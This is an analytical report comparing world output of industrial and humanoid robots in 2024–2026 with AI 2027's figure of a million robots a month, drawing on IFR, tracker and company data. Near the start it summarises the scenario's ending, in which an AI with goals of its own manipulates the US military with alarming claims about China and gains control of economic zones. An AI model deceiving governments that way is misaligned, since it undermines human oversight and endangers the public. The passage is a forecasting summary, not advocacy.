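# Robot production in 2024–2026 and the distance to a million robots a month

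## What a million robots a month means, and which robots count

Robots are machines that sense their surroundings, choose an action through a control system, and carry it out physically. Car and electronics plants have bought mechanical arms for decades, households buy robot vacuum cleaners by the million, and in recent years a few companies have begun building humanoid robots, which have a torso, arms and a head.

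AI forecasters now ask how fast robot production can grow. A company can copy software almost instantly, but it has to build each robot out of motors, gears and metal. Any forecast in which AI remakes the physical economy within a few years therefore implies a rate of robot production, stated or not. One well-known scenario puts the rate at a million new robots a month.

### The claim in AI 2027

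The figure of a million robots a month comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the project, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research during 2027, and within about a year a fictional American company has a superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

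The robots come in 2028, in the ending where the company keeps developing its AI despite signs that the AI has goals of its own. The American AI convinces the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, and Chinese AIs make the same case about the US in Beijing. Both governments then set up special economic zones, where an AI acts as central planner and the authorities waive red tape. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. Laid-off workers move in for very high pay, and the AI guides them through every detail of factory construction by smartphone and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the new factories make consumer goods or weapons, but most of the capacity is used to expand production. By the end of 2028 the zones produce "a million new robots per month". The figure seems to cover the American and Chinese zones together.

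In this passage, humans still make up the workforce and run much of the supply chain. In the footnotes to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe an early robot economy that depends on shipments from the ordinary economy, cannibalises its equipment and buys from its mines. They guess that factories would be converted about five times faster than in the Second World War, though they are very uncertain. The zones would rely on today's factories and parts suppliers throughout the first year, so these are a fair test of the claim.

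The figure of a million robots a month is best read as an order of magnitude. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the team tried to state what it thought most likely on the big questions, then filled in many details that it knew were individually unlikely. The monthly robot count looks like one of those details, since the plot would be much the same if the zones built half a million a month, or two million.

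The authors have also changed their dates, in both directions. In a note added to the scenario in November 2025, they explained that 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level general AI and that their medians were somewhat later. By AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had brought forward his median for AI that makes human programmers dispensable, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts slightly again and judged that AI was progressing at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. Its newer scenario, *AI 2040*, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 unless governments step in. If the build-up still took a year from there, production would reach a million robots a month around 2031.

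This leaves the rate to be checked unchanged but makes it somewhat easier to reach, because ordinary robot makers get a few more years to grow before the emergency begins.

### Seven ways to count one factory's robots

Robot makers, market trackers and industry bodies publish figures that sound alike but measure different things. Suppose a company opens a humanoid plant in January, a year after selling a pilot batch of 400 robots. Production starts slowly and speeds up towards December. The following January, the company could describe the same business with any of these numbers.

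| Measure | What it counts | The invented plant |
|---|---|---|
| Announced target | A future output figure that a company states, whether or not the line exists | 100,000 a year by 2030 |
| Design capacity | The yearly output that a line would reach with everything working | 10,000 a year |
| Run rate | The output of a short recent period, scaled up to a year | 6,000 a year (500 in December, times 12) |
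| Output | Robots that the plant actually built in the period | 2,400 |
| Shipments | Robots that left for customers in the period | 2,100 |
| Installations | Robots that newly went to work at customers' sites in the period | 1,500 |
| Operational stock | All robots in service at one moment | 1,800 |

The numbers differ for ordinary reasons. Three hundred finished robots are in the company's warehouse, and 600 more are with distributors or still in their crates. The installed stock is the year's 1,500 installations plus 400 from the pilot batch, minus 100 that customers have scrapped. A newspaper could accurately report any of the seven numbers, though the largest is 67 times the smallest.

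Published robot figures depend a good deal on who is counting. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's world body, reports annual installations, market trackers estimate shipments, and companies often cite capacity and targets. Even an accurate production figure can mislead about how robots are used. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* found that makers built more than 20,000 humanoids that year, up from fewer than 2,000 in 2024, but that the vast majority went to purposes such as research.

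The million robots a month in AI 2027 is the zones' rate of production at the end of 2028. Holding that rate for a year would produce 12 million robots, but the zones needn't build that many in 2028 to reach it. If their output doubled every month and reached a million in December, they would make about two million that year. Below, "the AI 2027 rate" means 12 million robots a year, and the natural comparison is with what the world's factories build now.

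### Doublings

Comparisons between numbers this far apart are easier in doublings. A workshop that goes from 100 robots a month to 800 has doubled its output three times, passing through 200 and 400 on the way. In general the number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of target output divided by present output:

number of doublings = log₂(target ÷ present)

For the workshop this gives log₂(800 ÷ 100) = 3. The result need not be a whole number. For example, a tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings. The doubling time is how long output takes to double, and multiplying it by the number of doublings gives the total time needed. The workshop needs a year and a half if its output doubles every six months, and twenty-four years if it doubles every eight years.

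Those two speeds are close to the recent trends for humanoids and factory arms respectively, so the choice of trend can matter more than the choice of target. A weakness of the method is that it treats going from 500 robots to 1,000 as equal to going from 500,000 to a million. The first is far easier, since a company can do it with a few more benches and technicians.

### The same year, counted five ways

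Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) counts vacuum cleaners, remotely operated surgical machines and humanoids as robots, and notes that not all robots use AI. By a definition this broad, world production passed a million robots a month some time ago.

The best single set of figures for comparing robot types is in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report by Denain and Rivière (2026) for the research institute Epoch AI. They estimated world output in 2025 for five types of robot and fitted a doubling time to the years 2022 to 2025. The monthly column below is their yearly figure divided by twelve.

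| Type | Output in 2025 | Per month | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 1,300 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 6,800 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 47,500 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 2.75 million | 42 months |
| Drones | about 16 million | 1.3 million | 33 months |

Together the five types come to nearly 50 million machines a year, or about 4.1 million a month, and drones alone exceed a million a month. Depending on which machines count as robots, the world already makes four times the AI 2027 rate (all five types), about a twentieth of it (arms only) or roughly 1/750 of it (humanoids only). People arguing about whether a million a month is plausible may have different rows of this table in mind.

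It isn't quite clear which row the million robots a month refers to. In the scenario, converted factories make "a variety of robots", which then help to build better factories. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo said explicitly that humanoids were only one kind, and he listed factory robots, autonomous vehicles, mining robots and construction robots, along with machine tools. But when Scott Alexander defended the million a month on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, his example was a company buying up American car plants to make humanoid robots.

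A better guide is what the robots are for, which in the scenario is building factories that build more robots. Vacuum cleaners don't help with that, and Denain and Rivière describe the wheeled category as mostly vacuum cleaners, with robotic lawn mowers growing fast. Four-legged robots go mainly to inspection, security and surveillance, and the cheapest now sell for about $1,600. The case for counting drones is stronger, because the scenario has a great many of them later on and the war in Ukraine has shown how quickly workshops can multiply their output. But drones are mostly used for observation or as explosive weapons. Counting them would make the million-a-month claim true today, but it wouldn't show whether factories can mass-produce machines that do manual work.

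### Two baselines: arms and humanoids

That leaves two rows, and both are needed. Industrial robots, as the IFR defines and counts them, are reprogrammable factory manipulators with three or more axes of movement, usually arms fixed in place. They are already used to make things, and their long production record gives us a basis for judging claims about future growth. Their output is 570,000 a year and would have to grow about 21-fold to match the AI 2027 rate.

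A count of robot arms leaves out mobile robots, such as warehouse carriers and machines for building sites and mines. It also doesn't show how little most arms can do without careful preparation. Epoch AI's assessment of what autonomous robots can do excluded the large majority of industrial robots now in use, because they follow scripts or a human operator. A million more of the same arms would give the zones plenty of welding capacity but few robots able to lay cable in a half-finished building.

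A humanoid that worked well could take over a job in a workplace designed for people, which is close to what the scenario's zones would need once human labour ran short. But very few are made today, and the growth rate is hard to interpret. Denain and Rivière call the current trend probably anomalous, since it starts from a very low base and most buyers want the machines for research or marketing. A count of humanoids also leaves out nearly all the robots that do paid work today. Some trackers include models on wheels and others don't, but this affects the count fairly little. Epoch's 16,000 and Interact Analysis's 20,000 or more differ by about a third of one doubling.

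Humanoid output is a fair stand-in for the starting point of any new kind of mobile robot with arms, because such a robot would begin where humanoids are now, with few units, few dedicated production lines and suppliers who have never seen large orders. The robots eventually built may well not be humanoid. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that production demands dexterity today only because people designed every process around workers with hands, and that capable AI could get far with simple grippers and new kinds of machine.

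Neither baseline covers the driverless vehicles on Kokotajlo's list, and they could change the answer. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the output of Tesla's Shanghai plant at 750,000 vehicles a year. Sixteen plants of that size would make 12 million a year, or a million a month. If every car that can drive itself counts as a robot, the existing car industry could reach that rate mainly by adding sensors and software to what it already builds. Those vehicles would give the zones transport, but the zones would still need something to unload the trucks.

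## How many industrial robots are made and installed

Statistics on industrial robots are much better than those on humanoids, because the IFR surveys nearly every maker once a year. Its latest results, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (24 September 2026), report that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, or about 50,000 a month. That was 11 percent more than in 2024, and the operational stock reached 5 million. At the AI 2027 rate of a million robots a month, it would take five months to build as many robots as are now in service.

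The IFR's announcement rounds the 2025 total, but the exact figure is very likely between 600,000 and 604,000. Scheuter (2025), in the *Foreword* to the IFR's previous yearbook, put the 2024 count at 542,076. Growth of 11 percent would bring that to between 599,000 and 604,000, allowing for rounding. Working back from the IFR's forecast for 2026, or from China's share of the total, gives much the same answer.

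### Five years above half a million

The strong result for 2025 followed three flat years. IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) reported that the 2024 total was more than double that of ten years earlier but 2 percent below the 2022 record. Installations had exceeded 500,000 every year since 2021. The figures marked "about" in the table come from applying the IFR's percentages to its published counts.

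| Year | World installations | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | over 500,000 | | |
| 2022 | about 553,000 | | |
| 2023 | about 541,500 | about 276,000 | about 265,000 |
| 2024 | 542,076 | 295,000 | about 247,000 |
| 2025 | just over 600,000 | 354,000 | about 248,000 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 655,000 | | |
| 2029 (forecast) | 806,000 | | |

Weak demand explains the plateau better than any limit on supply. Scheuter blamed a weak world economy, subdued investment, especially in Europe, and uncertainty over trade policy. Carmakers bought 6.9 percent fewer robots in 2024 than in 2023. When orders recovered in 2025, manufacturers delivered about 60,000 more robots within the year.

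Nearly all of those extra robots went to China. Chinese factories installed 59,000 more than in 2024, while the total for all other countries barely changed.

### How the IFR counts

Most large robot manufacturers report their installations directly to the IFR, by country, industry and application, according to *World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (Müller, 2025). National robotics associations also send figures, which the IFR uses to check the manufacturers' data and fill gaps. Müller, who directs the IFR's statistical department, considers the coverage almost complete.

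The IFR series measures installations, whereas a production ramp is measured by output. The two can differ widely for a single country because robots are traded internationally. Worldwide, exports and imports cancel out, so the only difference comes from the delay between building a robot and installing it. The IFR reduces this difference by accepting shipment figures in place of installations, so it counts some robots that are still with a system integrator, a firm that builds robots into complete production cells. If the delay averaged three months, output would be about 3 percent higher than installations in a year of 11 percent growth.

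A bigger worry is undercounting in China. The Chinese Robot Industry Alliance, which supplies the IFR with data on domestic makers, can legally report only on its own members, so the figures omit any Chinese company that stays outside the alliance and doesn't answer the IFR's survey. The size of this gap is hard to judge, but China is the most likely place for one because it is the largest market and has many young companies.

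The IFR's definition of an industrial robot excludes automated storage systems and machines that work only as part of another machine and under its control, such as the loaders built into machine tools. It includes the handlers that move silicon wafers in chip plants, as well as gantries and other designs that few people would call arms. An industrial-type arm that mixes drinks in a bar also counts. The definition may partly explain why the IFR's total is about 5 percent above the 570,000 robotic arms that Denain and Rivière estimated for 2025.

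The IFR calculates the operational stock by adding up the last 12 years of installations in every country except Japan, whose association reports its own figure. This method assumes that each robot works for exactly 12 years. A pilot study in 2000 suggested that 15 years might be more accurate. Müller expects the cheap robots of recent years to last less than five. If all robots lasted only five years, the stock at the end of 2025 would be about 2.7 million instead of 5 million.

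Service life affects how quickly new production adds to the stock of robots in use, because some new robots only replace old ones. Installations totalled about 600,000 in 2025 and the stock grew by roughly 420,000, so about 180,000 robots retired, on the IFR's assumption about service life. If shorter-lived robots take over the market, a larger share of each year's output will go to replacing old ones.

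Early figures tend to be close to the final ones. In June 2026, IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) gave a preliminary American count of 38,000 for 2025, and the final figure three months later was almost 38,500.

### China and the other markets

| Country | Installed in 2025 | Change on 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
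| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |

In 2025 China installed nine times as many robots as the United States, which overtook Japan to become the second-largest market. IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) put China's share of world installations at 54 percent in 2024, when the country's stock passed 2 million after doubling in three years. The share rose to 59 percent in 2025. Installations in Brazil rose 38 percent to almost 4,300, and the IFR thinks the likely cause was Chinese carmakers building plants there.

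Demand within China comes from several industries. According to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), electrical and electronics companies installed 96,400 robots in 2025, carmakers and their suppliers installed 78,900, up 38 percent, and the metal and machinery industry installed 78,700, up 44 percent. Machinery makers would be among the first to expand in a ramp-up of robot production, so growth in their installations could be an early sign of one, but at the current level they are only modernising ordinary plants.

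The more important change for a ramp is in who makes the robots. For decades, the Japanese companies Fanuc and Yaskawa and the European companies ABB and KUKA dominated the industry. Chinese makers held about 28 percent of their home market a decade ago and 57 percent in 2024, according to IntelliNews' *China installs more industrial robots than rest of world combined*. Their share slipped to 55 percent in 2025 because foreign suppliers' installations in China grew by 27 percent, to about 159,000, while Chinese makers' installations grew by 15 percent, to 195,000. Even without exports, Chinese companies supplied about a third of the industrial robots installed worldwide that year.

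The date at which Chinese makers overtook foreign ones depends on the source. The IFR puts it in 2024. *陸工業機器人安裝量冠全球 占比59%創新高*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, cites the research firm MIR, whose data put it in the first quarter of 2026. The IFR and MIR may classify companies differently. KUKA, a German brand owned by the Chinese appliance maker Midea, holds nearly a tenth of the Chinese market, so counting it as Chinese or foreign would be enough to shift the date.

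KUKA's figures also allow a rough check on the IFR's count. The company delivered more than 32,000 robots in China in 2025, for a market share of 9.6 percent. That implies a total market of around 335,000, about 5 percent below the IFR's 354,000, which is close for a market with so many sellers.

### China's official output figures

China's National Bureau of Statistics publishes a separate series that counts robots made in China, and it is growing much faster than the IFR's. Industrial robot output in August 2026 was 34.6 percent higher than a year earlier, according to *新安装量达35.4万台，中国保持全球最大工业机器人市场的地位* (央广网, China National Radio's website, 2026). According to the same article, the IFR expects Chinese installations to grow by 5 to 10 percent a year until 2029.

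Both figures can be right, because they measure different things:

output = installations + exports − imports + change in unsold stock

Trade accounts for part of the gap. China's robot exports rose 48.7 percent in 2025 and exceeded its imports for the first time, 聯合新聞網 reported. If exports exceeded imports in number as well as in value, China now makes more industrial robots than it installs, and output can keep growing quickly while home demand slows. Some robots in China's official series also appear in the IFR's figures for Brazil or Germany, so adding the two series would count them twice.

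A robot that a foreign company assembles in a Chinese plant counts as Chinese output, but the IFR credits it to a foreign supplier. The official series may also include products sold as industrial robots that the IFR's rules exclude, such as dedicated loading equipment. A growth rate for one month depends heavily on output in the same month a year earlier.

The official figures still set a useful upper limit. If Chinese installations grew by the full 34.6 percent in 2026 and those in other countries stayed flat, the world would install about 724,000 robots, roughly a tenth more than the 655,000 that the IFR forecasts. That difference is small compared with the twentyfold gap to a million robots a month.

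### Spare capacity in existing plants

If orders surged, robot makers could raise output fastest by using existing lines more fully, for example by adding shifts, since new plants would take longer. How much output they could add this way depends on the design capacity of their factories, which can't be determined from the IFR's figures. To comply with antitrust law, the IFR never releases data on single companies and withholds any figure based on fewer than four companies.

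Deliveries give a minimum estimate of robot makers' capacity. The industry supplied 553,000 robots in 2022 and 542,000 in 2024, so at least 2 percent of capacity was idle in 2024 unless makers had closed lines in between. Deliveries in 2025 give a better idea of the spare capacity, since makers increased them by 11 percent without any emergency. KUKA's deliveries in China rose by more than 30 percent that year. Chinese output rose by a third in the year to August 2026, which suggests that plants there either had considerable spare capacity or were adding lines quickly.

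Foreign makers installed about 34,000 more robots in China in 2025 than in 2024, but that increase overstates how readily they can raise production. The market in the rest of the world was flat and Chinese exports were rising, so foreign makers probably sold fewer robots elsewhere. Some of the additional robots in China may have been ones that Japanese or European customers would have bought in a better year.

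The data don't show how many robots the world's existing plants could make at full capacity. Even if those plants were running at half capacity, filling them would raise output to only 1.2 million a year, a tenth of the AI 2027 rate. Any further increase would require new production lines and more parts from suppliers.

The big four also differ in how much of the work they can do themselves. 聯合新聞網 describes Fanuc as making its own machine controllers, servo systems and robots, while KUKA has specialised in car plants, heavy-duty robots and system integration. A company that makes its own motors and controls can raise output without waiting for outside suppliers of those parts, but it has to expand several workshops at once.

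### The forecast to 2029

The IFR expects installations to rise by 9 percent to 655,000 in 2026, then by about 7 percent a year to 806,000 in 2029. That would be 67,000 robots a month in 2029, a fifteenth of the rate in AI 2027. If growth after 2026 is steady, installations would reach about 750,000 in 2028, the year the scenario's zones expand.

The IFR expects only slight growth in Japan. It thinks installations in South Korea may start growing again in 2027, after a long flat period, when new investment by carmakers takes effect. In China, growth of 5 to 10 percent a year would bring installations to between 430,000 and 520,000 in 2029.

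A year earlier, the IFR had forecast 575,000 installations in 2025 and more than 700,000 by 2028. The 2025 total was at least 25,000 higher, and the new forecast reaches 700,000 around 2027, a year sooner than the old one. The 2025 forecast was 4 or 5 percent too low, a reasonable error given that the market had been flat for the previous two years.

However, these forecasts are of little use for the scenario. Müller explains that the IFR bases them on economic conditions, technological progress and the views of leading robot makers, large users and national associations. They are informed guesses about normal business, and the IFR did not ask anyone in that group what would happen if governments and investors ordered ten million robots.

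### Professional service robots

The IFR counts service robots separately. These robots do useful tasks for people or equipment, and they include most self-driving warehouse carriers. Shipments of professional service robots, the kind that businesses buy, rose 24 percent to almost 250,000 in 2025, and 117,000 of them were for transport and logistics (IFR, 2026).

These carriers would be useful in the scenario's zones, because new factories need to move parts as well as assemble them. Adding the whole category to the industrial robots gives about 850,000 machines in 2025, or 71,000 a month, but this counts some machines twice. When a maker mounts an arm on a self-driving carrier, the IFR records the arm as an industrial robot and the carrier as a service robot. It also counts industrial-type arms that do service or medical work in both sets of statistics. The baseline leaves out this category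 because most of its machines can't handle objects. The IFR is starting a separate survey of humanoid makers, whose output is still tiny by comparison.

### The baseline

The industrial count is more likely to be too low than too high. Denain and Rivière's estimate and the market size implied by KUKA's share are both about 5 percent below the IFR's figures. But the survey misses some Chinese makers, the IFR's definition excludes some machines, and installations lag behind production. Together these could plausibly add 10 or 15 percent, though the amount is a matter of judgement.

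The baseline is therefore about 600,000 industrial robots made in 2025, or 50,000 a month, with a plausible range of 550,000 to 700,000 for the year.

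## How many humanoid robots are made

Nobody yet surveys humanoid makers the way the IFR surveys makers of industrial robots, so the worldwide totals are estimates by market research firms. The four main firms are Omdia in London, Counterpoint Research, the International Data Corporation (IDC) and Smart Analytics Global in California. Their estimates for 2025 range from 13,000 to about 20,000 robots, which is a wide range given that two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, supply more than half of all units.

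### Shipments from 2024 to 2026

Omdia's count for 2025 is the lowest, at about 13,000 shipments, of which AgiBot, a Shanghai start-up, delivered 5,168 (TechNode, 2026). Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 installations (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, 2026). IDC's total was about 18,000, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Smart Analytics Global forecast nearly 60,000 shipments in 2026. The South China Morning Post, quoted by Human Progress, called this nearly triple the previous year, so the firm's 2025 total must be a little over 20,000.

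Estimates for 2024 are much less certain. IDC estimates that shipments grew by 508 percent in 2025, which implies about 3,000 in 2024. Interact Analysis counted fewer than 2,000 robots built in 2024. In July 2024, Omdia (2024) forecast that shipments would grow by 83 percent a year to 38,000 in 2030, which implies about 1,000 in 2024. It also expected the market to pass 10,000 a year by 2027, but by its own count that happened in 2025. Because these estimates for 2024 range from about 1,000 to 3,000, growth rates measured from that year are very unreliable.

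Shipments rose steeply again in the first half of 2026. The Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported that Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, up from 5,100 a year earlier. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000, nearly four times its year-earlier figure. IDC credits AgiBot with 8,600 robots and 35 percent of the market, which implies a world total of about 24,600.

| Tracker | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Forecast for all of 2026 |
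|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia | about 13,000 | | |
| Counterpoint Research | 16,000 | over 22,000 | over 50,000 |
| IDC | about 18,000 | about 24,600 (implied) | |
| Smart Analytics Global | just over 20,000 (implied) | 19,100 | nearly 60,000 |

Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 robots in the third quarter of 2026, for a nine-month total of more than 38,000, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026). Makers would need to ship only 12,000 more in the fourth quarter to reach Counterpoint's forecast for the year, so that forecast now looks cautious. They would need to ship 22,000 to reach Smart Analytics Global's forecast.

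Shipments had already picked up in the second half of 2025, so comparisons with a year earlier exaggerate the recent pace. Counterpoint's figures imply about 5,500 robots in the first half of 2025, 10,500 in the second half and 22,000 in the first half of 2026. Smart Analytics Global's figures imply about 15,000 in the second half of 2025, and only about a quarter more in the first half of 2026.

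### Why the trackers disagree

Robot makers and market trackers define "humanoid" differently. IDC includes models on wheels (Tarre, 2026, *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025*). AgiBot's product range covers full-size humanoids, compact half-size ones and wheeled robots (Werner, *Omdia*). Unitree leaves wheeled two-armed robots out of its count. On the day IDC ranked AgiBot first for 2025 with about 5,200 units, Unitree announced that it had shipped more than 5,500.

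Rankings also depend on which heights are counted. Only 1,300 of AgiBot's 5,200 robots were full-size, which IDC defines as at least 1.5 metres tall, according to 张 (2026), in *IDC报告:2025年全球人形机器人出货量激增508%,智元领跑五大应用场景*. IDC still ranked AgiBot first in the full-size class. UBTech, a listed company in Shenzhen, claimed first place in the same class with 1,079 units, but it counts only robots taller than 160 centimetres that are neither toys nor remote-controlled, according to Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026), so both claims could be correct. At the other end of the market, the Chinese company NOETIX sells a humanoid called Bumi for less than $1,600.

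A count limited to full-size walking robots would be far smaller than any total in the table. IDC estimated the industry's 2025 revenue at about $440 million, of which full-size walking models made up 41.6 percent, or roughly $183 million. At an assumed average price of $50,000, that would be fewer than 4,000 robots.

Trackers also differ on whether to count robots that a company builds and keeps, most clearly in Tesla's case. Counterpoint credited Tesla with just under 800 robots in 2025, nearly 5 percent of the market. Omdia estimated between 150 and 500, and IDC listed Tesla's robot as still in internal testing. Morgan Stanley's analysts go furthest in leaving such machines out. Their forecasts cover only external sales and omit prototypes, pre-order trials and robots for internal use, according to a page that the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) carries. This may partly explain why they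 expected only about 28,000 sales in China in 2026, a figure Fortune (2026) reported in June.

The treatment of American robots can't explain why IDC's total is 5,000 above Omdia's, because IDC counts fewer of them. The difference lies mostly with Chinese companies. IDC gives Unitree about 5,000 units where Omdia gives it 4,200, and it credits the Shenzhen firm Leju with around 1,000 where Omdia has 500 at most. It also lists two small firms, Booster Robotics and NOETIX, at about 1,000 each. (Tarre's article calls them Accelerated Evolution and Songyan Dynamics, which are renderings of their Chinese names.)

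Some of the spread comes from comparing shipments with output. Unitree said it delivered more than 5,500 humanoids to end customers in 2025 and built more than 6,500, or about 18 percent more than it shipped, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026). If every maker had the same ratio, IDC's 18,000 shipments would correspond to about 21,000 robots built, which agrees with Interact Analysis's count of more than 20,000. Counterpoint described its 2025 number as installations, but it seems to use the same series for shipments, because its forecast of 50,000 shipments in 2026, a rise of 210 percent, implies about 16,000 in 2025.

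Many Chinese customers rent humanoids for shows and events, and AgiBot has invested in a rental platform that offers robots from several makers. A robot delivered to such a platform may count as shipped on arrival, even if nobody rents it. This does not distort production counts, since the robot has been built either way, but shipments can exceed demand from final users. Unitree's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, warns that weaker demand for rentals could spread to manufacturers and set off price competition.

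The trackers probably also share some of their sources, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that their figures are right. According to a Forbes comparison reposted by Counterpoint Research, Counterpoint and Smart Analytics Global rank the same five makers in the same order for the first half of 2026, and both give Unitree a 31 percent share. Smart Analytics Global's figures are lower than Counterpoint's by similar proportions, 13 percent for AgiBot, about 16 percent for Unitree and about 15 percent for the total. This suggests that the two firms look at the same companies but apply different rules about what counts as a shipment, or when. IDC describes the market's data as fragmented and without a standard benchmark, and says that its own team in China tracks about 90 percent of world shipments maker by maker. Its figures for the rest must be partly guesswork.

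### The makers

The 2025 column below gives the range of figures from Omdia, Counterpoint, IDC and the companies. The 2026 columns use Counterpoint's data, and the third-quarter units are its market shares multiplied by 16,000.

| Maker | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 5,100–5,200 | 9,700 | about 4,600 |
| Unitree | 4,200–5,500 | over 7,000 | about 4,200 |
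| UBTech | 400–1,079 | about 1,000 | about 3,200 |
| Galbot | 400–1,000 | over 1,100 | about 800 |
| Booster Robotics | about 1,000 | under 650 | about 850 |
| Leju | 150–1,000 | 650 | under 800 |
| Tesla | 0–800 | under 650 | under 800 |
| Figure AI, Agility Robotics | tens to 500 each | under 650 each | under 800 each |

AgiBot's shipments grew fastest in the first half of the year and then stopped growing. They averaged 4,850 robots a quarter in the first two quarters, slightly more than in the third. Counterpoint's numbers for AgiBot are possible but look a little high compared with the company's own production count. AgiBot's 20,000th robot came off the line in September, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026). Omdia's figure for 2025 and Counterpoint's for the first nine months of 2026 add up to about 19,500 shipments.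 That leaves only about 500 robots, plus whatever AgiBot built in the last days of September, to cover everything it shipped before 2025 and all its unsold stock. Using Smart Analytics Global's lower count for the first half, 8,400, would leave about 1,800.

Unitree, a Hangzhou company first known for its four-legged robots, depends heavily on one mid-size model, the G1, for its humanoid sales. According to Counterpoint, G1 sales rose from about 3,500 robots a quarter in the first half of 2026 to 4,200 in the third quarter.

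World shipments of humanoid robots in the third quarter were about 5,000 above the quarterly average for the first half, and UBTech supplied more than half of the increase, roughly 2,700 robots. ITHome links UBTech's increase to a new line of lifelike robots for reception desks, guided tours and exhibitions. One quarter of data isn't enough to tell whether orders on that scale will continue.

The remaining Chinese makers are much smaller. Galbot, which supplies robots to shops and pharmacies, and Booster, which sells mainly to developers, schools and robot competitions, each had about 5 percent of the third-quarter market. Leju dropped out of the top five. Trackers disagree about Leju more than about any other Chinese maker. For 2025, Omdia's range starts at 150 units, Counterpoint's market share implies about 800, and IDC's figure is around 1,000.

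Omdia puts Figure AI, Agility Robotics and Tesla in its band of 150 to 500 units, alongside three Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026). But IDC estimates that Figure and Agility shipped only tens of robots each, mostly for pilot projects. American companies' shipments seem to have stayed small in 2026. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reports that Smart Analytics Global attributes more than 97 percent of first-half shipments to Chinese makers. All makers outside China together therefore shipped fewer than 600 robots in that period.

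Estimates of China's share of humanoid robots in 2025 range from about 80 to 95 percent. IDC estimates that Chinese companies made 95 percent of shipments, while the bank Barclays, cited by Fortune, gives 85 percent. Counterpoint's "more than 80 percent" is the share of robots installed in China, not the share made by Chinese companies. Xinhua's figure is 14,400 Chinese humanoids, or about 80 percent of the world total, according to Global Times (2026). Because 14,400 is exactly 80 percent of IDC's total of 18,000, Xinhua's figure may combine two trackers' results instead of being a separate count.

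Customs data don't establish how many humanoid robots are made. China exported more than 10,000 "intelligent biomimetic robots" in the first half of 2026, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026), but that category presumably includes four-legged robots, which Unitree sells abroad in large numbers. Smart Analytics Global estimates that Chinese customers took more than 85 percent of all humanoids, which implies that fewer than 3,000 went to customers elsewhere.

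China has more than 140 humanoid makers, according to Global Times, and Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* (2026) counts more than 300 worldwide. Most of them make very few humanoids. In the first half of 2026, the five largest companies shipped 86 percent of the total. If the other 135 Chinese makers had shipped all the rest, they would have averaged 23 robots each in those six months.

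### Checking the counts against company accounts

Company accounts are better evidence than announcements, because auditors check them and misstating them to investors can bring legal trouble. Unitree's are the most useful, since its prospectus lists humanoids separately from other products. The company sold 5 humanoids in 2023 and 410 in 2024, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*. China Daily gives the total for 2023–2025 as 5,632, which leaves 5,217 for 2025. The revenue figures in the table come from 张 (2026), in *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至*.

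| Year | Humanoids sold | Humanoid revenue (yuan) | Revenue per robot (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 2.97 million | 593,400 |
| 2024 | 410 | 107 million | 261,000 |
| 2025 | 5,217 | 868 million | 166,400 |

The last column matches Unitree's published average prices to within 1 percent in every year, so units times price fits revenue. This makes the 2025 sales figure the most reliable number in the humanoid business. That figure is about 300 below the "more than 5,500" shipments that Unitree announced. The most likely reason is timing, because a company can ship a robot in December and book the sale in January, but the prospectus may also define sales and shipments differently.

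Unitree sold 5,217 robots. Omdia's figure of 4,200 was 19 percent too low, Counterpoint's 27 percent share, or about 4,300 robots, was 17 percent too low, and IDC's figure of about 5,000 was 4 percent too low. Omdia and Counterpoint both published in the first half of January, before Unitree had released its results. Correcting the Unitree figure alone raises Omdia's world total to about 14,000 and Counterpoint's to about 17,000.

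The 2026 figures are harder to reconcile. Global Times reported that Unitree's revenue for the first nine months was 1.817 billion yuan, up 56 percent on a year earlier. On Counterpoint's numbers, the company shipped about 11,200 humanoids in that time. At the 2025 average price, those humanoids would have brought in nearly 1.9 billion yuan, more than Unitree earned from all its products. Either the price has dropped a long way or Counterpoint's count is too high.

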